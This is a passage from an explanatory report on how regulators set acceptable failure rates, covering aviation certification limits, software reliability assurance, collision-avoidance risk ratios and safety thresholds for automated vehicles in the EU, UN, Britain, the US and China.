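### No single failure may be catastrophic

Separately from the probability requirements, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, even if the part almost never fails. The manufacturer has to assume that the part will fail during a flight and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The only general exception is when the manufacturer persuades the regulator that the failure is so physically implausible that it will never happen, and the FAA does not allow probabilities in that argument.

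EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* reports that flight control surfaces jam between once in a million and once in 10 million flight hours. A manufacturer may not rely on this rarity and has to assume that a surface has jammed in any position it normally reaches in flight. It also has to show that, given the jam, the further failures that would prevent a safe landing have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

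Manufacturers therefore build in backups, which also bring very small probabilities within reach. Suppose, in an invented example, that an aeroplane is lost only if two flight computers both fail, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. On a five-hour flight each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability per flight hour of losing both is

$$\frac{(5 \times 10^{-5})^2}{5} = 5 \times 10^{-10}$$

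which is half the limit. Testers can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, and multiplication does the rest.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in a thousand computer failures came from something that stops both computers, such as a shared power fault, the aeroplane would lose both about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Engineers look for shared causes such as fires, leaks, maintenance mistakes and errors in a common specification.

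A backup may also have failed unnoticed several flights ago. If one more failure would then cause a catastrophe, the probability that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the remaining failure has to be remote, at around 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The product of the two probabilities must still meet the overall limit, so a backup that is out of order one time in 1,000 can be paired only with a main system that fails no more than about once in a million hours.

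Analysts normally assign a probability of 1 to conditions that an aeroplane is designed for, such as flying in cloud, and the FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some rarer ones. Analysts therefore do not have to estimate how often an aeroplane will meet every kind of weather. This removes much of the uncertainty about the scenario distribution, but it makes the design more demanding.

The method's weak point is the grading, which comes before any calculation and depends partly on what the pilots will do. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both times, a false reading from one sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it quickly. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that, among other things, called for failure modes and pilots' response times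 to be documented. The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

The FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, the analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly. An analysis of an autonomous aircraft cannot rely on a pilot's response. Some failures that count as major because a crew can cope with them would therefore presumably be hazardous or catastrophic in such an aircraft, and the limits on their probability would be a hundred or ten thousand times stricter, respectively.

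### Looser limits for smaller aircraft

The one-in-a-billion limit does not apply to all aircraft. In *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), the FAA repeats the Concorde calculation for single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds, with different inputs. When visibility is poor, these aeroplanes have a fatal accident about once in 10,000 flight hours. Again about 10% of the accidents result from the aeroplane's systems, but the FAA assumes only ten catastrophic failure conditions:

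$$\frac{10^{-4} \times 0.1}{10} = 10^{-6}$$

The limit is a thousand times looser than for an airliner. A factor of a hundred comes from the worse accident record, and a factor of ten from the shorter list of failure conditions. The FAA sets limits for four classes this way, basing each on accident data and engineering judgement.

| Class | Typical aeroplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
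| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| II | Several piston engines, or one or more turbines, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| III | Any of these engine types, over 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| IV | Commuter aeroplane | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

Aviation standards allow more failures in small aeroplanes than in airliners, even though small aeroplanes already crash more often. This is because small aeroplanes once had to meet standards written for airliners, which made new safety equipment so expensive that fewer owners installed it. An instrument that fails once in a million hours can still save lives if the aeroplane would otherwise fly without one.

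The FAA later proposed dropping the divisions by weight and engine type in *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes*, and the new rules took effect in 2017. They cover aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds, and sort them into four levels by number of passengers. Lectromec, an aircraft-wiring company, summarises the simplified assessment available for Level 1 aeroplanes, which carry at most one passenger, and Level 2 aeroplanes, which carry two to six. The rules state general safety objectives and leave much of the method to industry standards, such as ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2021). The four older classes remain in the 2011 guidance, which the FAA still listed as active in December 2025.

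EASA divides electric aircraft that take off vertically, such as air taxis, into two categories. Aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas belong to Category Enhanced and must be able to continue to a safe landing site after a critical failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ to them, although they are far smaller than airliners. Aircraft in the Basic category only have to be able to make a controlled emergency landing.

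Many drones carry nobody, so the danger is to people below and to other aircraft. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment for flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not need full certification. The assessor rates the risk on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people underneath, then rates the risk of meeting other aircraft. The two ratings together determine which of six levels applies to the operation. Higher levels require the operator to meet stricter safety objectives and provide stronger evidence. The same drone may therefore need much more evidence to fly over a city than over empty farmland.

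### Why nobody shows it by flying

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aeroplanes flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that many hours. If the design changed at all, the earlier hours might no longer count.

Flight tests have another purpose and work like falsification, since a failure counts as a defect to remove. In its guidance for small aeroplanes, the FAA says that a typical certification flight test is too small a sample for probability values to be appropriate. If a failure with any effect on safety occurs during these tests, the manufacturer has to find its root cause and correct it.

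For mechanical and electrical parts, engineers can combine measured failure rates, as in the example of the two computers. Software is harder to assess because it does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the program receives inputs that trigger it. Two identical computers running the same program will both fail on those inputs, so a second copy provides no protection against the mistake.

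In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. Ordinary testing takes far too long. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers fix faults, do not help enough. The faults that remain near the end rarely cause failures, so observing the trend at such low rates still takes too much testing.

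A third approach is to have separate teams write different versions of the program and let one take over when another fails. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 30,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, close to the limit. Demonstrating the rate for one version takes only 90,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred computers could complete in under six weeks.

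Butler and Finelli object to the assumption that the versions fail independently. Different programmers may misread the same ambiguous sentence in a specification or mishandle the same difficult case. If one in a thousand failures affected both versions, they would fail together about once in 30 million hours, which is roughly thirty times too often. Ruling this out by experiment would require observing both versions long enough to measure how often they fail together, and that rate was already too low to measure.

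Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software-reliability researchers in London, approached the problem in the same year by asking what a person can reasonably believe after a long run without failures. Start with no opinion about the failure rate *λ*, so that every value is equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

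When *t* equals *T*, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give a 50% chance of another thousand. For a 50% chance that a fleet will complete 50 million hours without a failure, the tester needs 50 million failure-free hours. For a 95% chance, the tester needs nearly a billion.

An engineer who knows how carefully a program was written, or how well similar programs have performed, can start with a more favourable opinion of its reliability. But if the tests are short compared with the claimed time between failures, almost all the confidence comes from that opinion, which itself needs justification. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

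### Assurance levels for software

Regulators largely accept the point and ask manufacturers for development assurance rather than a calculated failure probability for software. Development assurance is planned, documented work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. Regulators expect more of this work when an error could have worse consequences.

The usual standard for software is called DO-178 in the United States and ED-12 in Europe. EASA recognises it as one acceptable method in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). The standard has five levels, based on the failure condition the software could contribute to: catastrophic for level A, hazardous for B, major for C and minor for D. Level E software has no effect on safety.

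The levels differ, among other things, in how thoroughly the tests have to exercise the program. For example, a program might contain an instruction to raise the spoilers, the panels that reduce a wing's lift after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are at idle. At level C, the tests have to execute the instruction at least once. At level B, they also have to include a case in which the combined condition is false. At level A, they have to show that each of the two inputs can change the outcome by itself, which takes three cases: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. This kind of coverage measures how much of the program the tests have reached. It doesn't measure how many of the situations an aircraft could encounter are included in the tests. If the specification leaves out a situation, even complete coverage of the program may not reveal the omission.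 The FAA therefore also expects developers to check that the requirements are complete and correct.

The required level also varies with the class of aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, a main system whose failure would be catastrophic typically needs level A in a commuter aeroplane, B in Class III, and C in Classes I and II.

Level A and the rate of one failure in a billion hours both belong to the catastrophic row of the table, but nobody has demonstrated that they are equivalent. A level describes what the developers did, and the failure rate of the result remains unknown. When EASA revised its guidance, Airbus agreed that the effort should match the severity, but objected in a comment published by EASA that assigning a level "is not a Safety Objective".

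The industry's best answer to Butler, Finelli and Littlewood is its record in service. The FAA has left the Concorde figures unchanged because, in its view, aeroplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe. That record is good evidence for the combination of backups, careful development and trained pilots, but weaker evidence for a new kind of system that lacks one of them. The FAA partly allows for this. When adequate data are missing, as they may be for a novel system, it asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design, and it accepts follow-up in service as a way to collect the data.

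### Collision avoidance and the risk ratio

A catastrophic failure condition usually begins with something going wrong in the aeroplane. A collision-avoidance system responds to an existing danger, another aircraft on a conflicting course. It tells the pilots to climb or descend, but this sometimes fails, for instance because the other aircraft turns at the last moment. The system's components may all be working properly when that happens.

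Some of the system's problems still fit the severity table. The FAA says that the reliability required of a protective system depends on how often the danger arises as well as on how bad it is. In some cases it accepts a protective system with no backup, such as fire protection in a cargo hold, if any single failure that disables it meets the standard for a major condition. But this concerns a system that has stopped working. To judge how well a working collision-avoidance system protects an aircraft, assessors use a relative measure, the risk ratio:

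$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

A risk ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 means that it prevents every near collision. The numerator must include any near collisions that the system causes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system. With it, 80 of these still do, and the system's advice creates 30 new near collisions in encounters that would have ended safely. The risk ratio is 110/1,000, or 0.11. Counting only the original 1,000 encounters would give 0.08.

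The encounters come from an encounter model, which is a scenario distribution for pairs of aircraft. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built such models from radar recordings of American airspace. A model describes how often aircraft meet at various speeds, heights and angles, and how they tend to turn, climb and accelerate in the following seconds. The assessor draws many encounters from it and simulates each twice, with and without the collision avoidance system. Developers used this method for ACAS X, the successor to the system airliners now carry, and compared the two systems on the same encounters. They also counted unnecessary alerts, because pilots who receive too many may stop trusting the system. Separately, researchers used a method called adaptive stress testing to search for encounters in which ACAS X fails.

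The braking car shows why a relative measure is useful. Suppose an add-on halves the car's reaction time, which shortens its stopping distance to 10.8 m. The collision probability falls from 4.3 to 1.3 in 10,000 step-outs, a risk ratio of 0.31. If the standard deviation of the pedestrian's distance is 10 m instead of the assumed 8 m, the collision probability without the add-on is about nine times higher, but the risk ratio rises only to 0.46. The error in the scenario distribution affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so much of it cancels. An assessor can therefore be fairly sure that the add-on helps, even if they are very unsure how often the car will hit someone.

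A risk ratio cannot replace an absolute limit, however. A system that prevents nine in ten near collisions may be excellent in quiet airspace but inadequate where conflicts are a hundred times more frequent. The ratio also needs a baseline, which for an aircraft with pilots is the same flight without the system's advice. An autonomous aircraft may have nobody on board to look out for traffic, so its assessor has to choose the baseline.

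### Software that learns from examples

Machine learning fits poorly into development assurance. Programmers of conventional software can trace each line to the requirement it serves. Nobody can do this for the millions of numbers inside a neural network that recognises runways in camera images, because training set them all together. Code coverage is also nearly meaningless for such a network, which typically performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image. One photograph can therefore exercise almost all the code, whether or not the network recognises the runway.

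The agencies are extending the existing approach to new steps, such as choosing the training data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE and EUROCAE, which write standards for the industry, set up a joint group to produce a development process for machine learning, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The second kind is harder to certify because the software changes after the assessor has examined it.

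## Acceptable failure in urban automated driving

Road regulators mostly compare an automated vehicle with a human driver, and have no equivalent of aviation's table of limits for each kind of failure. They disagree about which human driver to use and whether to put a number on the comparison. The European Union has come closer to setting a number than the other large markets, but only in a footnote.

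### One death in ten million hours

EU rules require a fully automated vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. A robotaxi that works only in one city and only in dry weather must therefore pose no more risk than people driving there in dry weather.

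The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, but must take into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology, where this information exists. The footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for cars, buses, coaches and trucks.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the figure "merely one example". A manufacturer may count injuries, collisions or impact energy instead of deaths, and may measure them per kilometre or per trip. It also chooses the human-driven service used for comparison: taxis for a robotaxi, buses for a shuttle, trucks for freight between depots. If no data exist on a comparable service, it may rely on expert judgement. The approval authority then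 decides whether the case is convincing.

Ciuffo and colleagues also give reasons to distrust the figure. It is an average over the whole transport system, so it may not suit any particular vehicle or city. It also does not separate careful drivers from the rest, and people involved in fatal accidents are not typical of careful drivers. They suggest that a manufacturer could choose a stricter threshold to allow for this, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

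The EU figure resembles the overall limit that British regulators set for Concorde, but it counts deaths, while the Concorde limit counted severe accidents caused by an aircraft's systems, and one such accident can kill a hundred people. The wording of the EU figure also makes no exception for crashes that were someone else's fault.

For the braking car, suppose that one collision in a hundred is fatal, since most of the impacts are slow. With 4.3 collisions in 10,000 step-outs, the car causes 4.3 deaths in a million step-outs. If a pedestrian steps out once every 43 hours, this hazard alone uses up the whole allowance:

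$$\frac{4.3 \times 10^{-6}}{43 \text{ h}} = 10^{-7} \text{ deaths per hour}$$

On a busier street, with a step-out every ten hours, the car would exceed the figure more than fourfold.

To be approved, however, the vehicle must meet the requirements for particular scenarios, such as the formula for avoidable collisions, as well as the overall risk threshold. The threshold covers the risk that remains in situations for which the regulation has no explicit rule, or where the vehicle falls short under unusual conditions.

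The amendment of March 2026 did not change the definition of unreasonable risk or the paragraph on acceptance criteria. It added the annex on valet parking and reworded a few other definitions. According to the European Commission, driverless vehicles had been able to enter the market only under a small-series scheme, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year in the EU. The Commission began to lift this limit with the amendment, starting with valet parking.

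The cap limits how well the footnote's figure can be checked in service. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove ten hours a day, they would cover about 5.5 million hours in a year. At the threshold rate, they would cause about 0.55 deaths a year, so a year without a death would be weak evidence that the fleet met the threshold.

### The competent and careful driver

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, approved two sets of rules for automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), their technical requirements are largely the same, but their legal force differs. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global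 Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to write it into domestic law.

Twelve parties voted for GTR 26, including the EU, the United States, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, the parties to the 1958 agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day, around January 30, 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that this was expected to take roughly one month.

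Both sets of rules require the system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but neither defines that driver's performance numerically. Manufacturers demonstrate safety mainly through a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the braking car, one claim might be that it protects pedestrians at least as well as a careful driver would. The manufacturer would support this claim with recordings of real pedestrians stepping into the road, simulations, track tests and an argument that the simulations resemble real streets.

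Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and have an audited safety management system, the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely on these requirements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This suits vehicles that will meet widely varying traffic, because a manufacturer can tune a car to pass a fixed list of tests without making it safe in other situations. But it leaves more to the judgement of the person who reviews the safety case.

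The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the draft but objected that it compares the system with a competent and careful driver without defining a baseline or saying how to show equivalence. It also objected to the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". No driver can promise that, because sensors can be blocked, people are unpredictable and vehicles take time to stop. The Alliance prefers measurable criteria for particular scenarios and a general ban on unreasonable risk.

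Regulators have tried to say more about the driver in the accompanying guidance. A British proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept, allowing for national differences. A revised wording in the same document adds that no single approach is presumed better. A manufacturer may compare the system with a reference driver, such as a computer model with a human reaction time, or show that the system behaves as a careful driver does. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the working party on automated vehicles had submitted a guidance document for both sets of rules to the forum by November 13, 2026.

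The choice of reference driver can reverse the verdict. Give a human driver a reaction time of 1 s, twice that of the braking car, and the same brakes. At 10 m/s this driver needs 18.3 m to stop and hits about 34 pedestrians in 10,000 step-outs, eight times as many as the car. Now suppose that the driver notices the parked vans and slows to 7 m/s before anyone appears. The stopping distance becomes

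$$7 \times 1 + \frac{7^2}{2 \times 6} = 11.1 \text{ m}$$

and the driver hits about 1.5 in 10,000, roughly a third of the car's 4.3. The car beats a driver who merely pays attention and loses to one who anticipates.

### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with them than without them. The act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and to pay particular regard to it when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, contains a draft with ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather.

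The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Danger varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collision data also becomes available only after the vehicles are in service, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

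It proposes instead to judge behaviour, as an examiner does in a driving test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The weakest step in the plan is the department's assumption that vehicles which show these behaviours will, as a group, be as safe as careful and competent drivers. An examiner who watches a person drive well for forty minutes can rely on a lifetime's experience of how people see and think. A machine may drive just as well for forty minutes and then fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. If it makes a fatal mistake once in a million hours, the examiner has almost no chance of seeing one. The assumption therefore badly needs a later check, which the act provides by requiring an annual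 report on the fleet's performance.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be objective enough for them to do so. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026. The vote for GTR 26 does not create one. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start a process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, but a country that concludes it cannot do so need only give written notice of why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

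NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance. On July 31, 2026, it published a list of possible topics, including safety cases and validation methods, and it is taking comments for a year. Because the guidance is voluntary, it will not set a binding national threshold. The agency can still act against a safety defect once vehicles are on the road, as in the recall of Waymo's cars over their behavior around school buses, but a recall does not establish in advance how many failures are acceptable.

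China voted for GTR 26, and its representative told the forum that the country was willing to implement it. In January 2026 China had already described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit its own regulatory system. The Chinese rules may therefore end up more specific than the UN text.

### Which driver, and how much better?

Before Parliament passed the British act, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three standards: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful one, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. The responses listed by the Scottish Law Commission include the view that all three standards were too low.

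The average driver is an easier standard than it may seem, because a small number of bad drivers raise the average crash rate. Suppose careful drivers cover 95% of all miles and crash once per million miles, while drunk, distracted and reckless drivers cover the other 5% and crash ten times as often. The average is then

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.45 \text{ crashes per million miles}$$

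An automated car with 1.3 crashes per million miles is safer than this average, but it crashes 30% more often than the drivers who cover nearly all the miles. A passenger who switches from a sober taxi driver to this car is in more danger.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed a different test, under which licensing such systems is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and "positive risk balance" has since become a common name for the idea that safety gains must outweigh any new dangers. The British act's second aim, that roads be safer than they would otherwise be, is similar.

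Strictly applied, a risk balance compares total harm, which depends on the injury rate per mile, how much the vehicles drive and what they replace. Suppose a robotaxi causes 20% fewer injuries per mile than the cars it replaces, but drives 40% more miles because it travels empty between passengers. Total injuries then rise by 12%, since 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. The balance is even worse if many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. Most comparisons of crash rates ignore these effects and report only rates per mile.

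Others want automated vehicles to be several times safer than people. In a survey published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues in China found that respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. One argument for such a margin is that safety estimates are uncertain. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a car that appears 20% safer than a human driver may be more dangerous, but one that appears five times safer is probably still an improvement.

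Requiring a higher level of safety delays the introduction of automated cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared introducing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier introduction saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled. This result depends on the cars really being 10% safer at the start, which is hard to establish in advance because the difference is small, and on their improving afterwards.

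British ministers have proposed the middle option, that automated vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Several people who answered an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms. That is true, but the American carmakers pointed out that the ministers' standard has the same problem.

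### From deaths per mile to deaths per hour

Putting a number on any of these standards requires a human benchmark, and American statistics give deaths per mile while the EU footnote gives deaths per hour. In 2024, by NHTSA's estimate, about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles drove. The estimate for the first half of 2025 was lower, at 1.06. To convert, multiply by speed. A car in a city might average 20 mph, including stops:

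$$\frac{1.2}{10^8 \text{ miles}} \times 20 \ \frac{\text{miles}}{\text{hour}} = 2.4 \times 10^{-7} \text{ deaths per hour}$$

This is 2.4 times the EU's indicative figure. Part of the gap exists because American roads are deadlier than most European ones.

The hourly rate depends as much on the assumed speed as on the death rate per mile. At 12 mph it is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and at 30 mph it is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. A limit per hour also allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. At 20 mph, the EU figure allows one death in 200 million miles, but at 10 mph it allows one in 100 million. A robotaxi stuck in a traffic jam adds hours to its record at almost no risk while covering almost no distance.

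The death rate across all roads is a poor benchmark for a vehicle that drives only in a city. In 2023 the US rate was about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles on urban roads and about 1.7 on rural ones. But urban roads include freeways, which are much safer per mile than streets with junctions and pedestrians. If, for illustration, freeways carried 40% of urban miles at a rate of 0.6, the remaining streets would need a rate of about 1.4 for the urban average to be 1.1.

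About 30% of US road deaths occur in crashes that involve a drunk driver. If the same share applies to city streets, and drunk drivers cover 1% or 2% of the miles, excluding them lowers the rate from 1.4 to about 1.0. Newer cars protect their occupants better and often brake automatically. If this reduces deaths by a quarter, the rate for a sober driver in a new car is about 0.75. The last three rows of the table depend on these assumptions.

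| Comparison | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per hour at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| All US roads, 2024 | 1.2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Urban roads, with freeways, 2023 | 1.1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| City streets only | 1.4 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| City streets, sober drivers | 1.0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| City streets, sober drivers, new cars | 0.75 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

An automated car with 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would be safer than the typical driver on the same streets but have a death rate 60% higher than a sober driver in a new car, and its maker could truthfully report either comparison. If the car had to be five times safer than that sober driver, the limit would fall to 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, about three times stricter than the EU figure.

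Some proposals are much stricter. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, argued for a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the same number as aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. They estimated that human driving causes 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour and wanted a thousandfold improvement. At 20 mph the American rate is about a quarter of their estimate, so in a city their target would mean an improvement of about 240 times.

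When two cars collide and one person dies, the national total includes one death, but that death belongs in the record of both cars. If an operator counts every death in a crash involving its vehicles, comparing the result with the benchmark of 1.2 would therefore make its cars look considerably more dangerous than they are. Fatal crashes in the United States involve about one and a half vehicles on average, so the matching benchmark is roughly 1.8.

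Because deaths are rare, analysts often also use injuries or damage as benchmarks, but those records are less complete. NHTSA has estimated that about a third of injury crashes are not reported to police. If an automated fleet reports every injury while the human figure comes only from police reports, the human figure must be raised by about half to make the two comparable. This adjustment is an estimate, and any error in it directly changes the threshold for acceptable failure.

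### When a good average hides harm

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects to using any such average as the test. He makes this argument in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and in work with William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. They accept that automated vehicles should reduce harm overall, but argue that this is not enough to make a vehicle acceptable.

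Part of the objection concerns who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths over some period, 60 among people in vehicles and 40 among pedestrians. Automated cars driving the same distance would cause 70 deaths, 20 among people in vehicles and 50 among pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 25%, even though pedestrians gain nothing from the ride. Under an overall threshold, this counts as an unqualified success. It would also count as one under the EU's definition of unreasonable risk taken alone, because that definition refers to the overall level of risk.

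Whether a failure is acceptable also depends on how the harm happens. A person who runs a red light and kills somebody cannot defend themselves by citing thirty years of safe driving. Koopman and Widen argue that the law should hold a computer driver to the same duty of care. On this view, a fleet that repeatedly passes stopped school buses would be unacceptable even with an excellent injury rate, because a careful driver does not do that.

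If a regulator refused the cars in the example, 30 more people would die. Kalra and Groves's argument against waiting applies here too, since deaths that happen because a safer system is not yet on the road are as real as any others, although nobody can name the victims. But the regulator may have options besides accepting the cars as they are or refusing them. If the maker can correct the software that endangers pedestrians, or keep the cars off streets where many people walk, the regulator can require that and keep most of the benefit.

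A more awkward difficulty is statistical. An assessor who divides road users into enough groups will find one that seems worse off by chance. With 20 independent groups, and a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

even if the vehicles are exactly as safe as human drivers for every group. Small groups, such as wheelchair users, may also have too few crashes for a real increase to show up. The assessor therefore has to choose the groups in advance and, for the smallest ones, rely on testing particular scenarios instead of waiting for crash statistics.

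Carelessness is easier to deal with, because a rule about behaviour can be applied without knowing a crash rate. One can require a car to stop for a school bus and count every time it does not. A software update can also correct a fault in a whole fleet at once, which retraining could not do for human drivers. Until then, every car in the fleet has the same fault, and Waymo's experience with school buses suggests that the first update may not fix it.

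Regulators have in practice accepted much of Koopman's point. The EU regulation forbids a system from prioritising the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside, and its scenario requirements apply no matter how good the overall figure is. Under the British draft, vehicles should obey the law and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not define how large an increase is disproportionate, so an assessor could not tell from it whether 50 pedestrian deaths instead of 40 would be too many.

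## Why thresholds differ and how to choose one

Aviation's best-known limit is one in a billion per flight hour, and the EU's indicative figure for automated vehicles is one in ten million per hour of operation. The aviation limit applies to how often a single failure condition occurs, while the EU figure applies to total deaths for the whole vehicle, so the hundredfold difference does not by itself show that aviation is stricter.

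To compare them, take an airliner with 150 people on board and the hundred catastrophic failure conditions that regulators assumed for Concorde. If every condition is exactly at its limit and kills everybody, the total is

$$100 \times 10^{-9} \times 150 = 1.5 \times 10^{-5} \text{ deaths per flight hour}$$

This is 150 times the EU's total for a road vehicle. Divided among the 150 people on board, it is 10⁻⁷ per person per hour, the same as the EU figure for a car whose only occupant bears all the risk. Airliners are far safer in practice than these ceilings require, but the ceilings are not evidence that aviation regulators demand a hundred times more safety than road regulators do.

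The choice between miles and hours matters as much. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per vehicle mile for American commercial aviation in 2010–2015, about a fiftieth of the road rate, and proposes it as a target for automated cars. For a car travelling at 20 mph, that target is 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. An airliner flies about 500 miles an hour, so its hourly rate is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, slightly worse than the EU figure. If "as safe as flying" means matching aviation's rate per hour instead of per mile, the limit for a car at 20 mph is therefore 25 times higher.

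### The braking car under two limits

The braking car hits 4.3 pedestrians in 10,000 step-outs. Now put it on a quiet street with one step-out per 100 hours, and assume that 2% of collisions are fatal, twice the share assumed earlier:

$$\frac{4.3 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.02}{100 \text{ h}} = 8.6 \times 10^{-8} \text{ deaths per hour}$$

Step-outs alone account for 86% of the EU's indicative total, which leaves 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour for junctions, cyclists, other vehicles and everything else. Mobileye's researchers proposed a total limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, and the car's death rate from step-outs alone is 86 times that.

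The counterexamples are the same under both limits, so a search for failures would give both regulators the same list.

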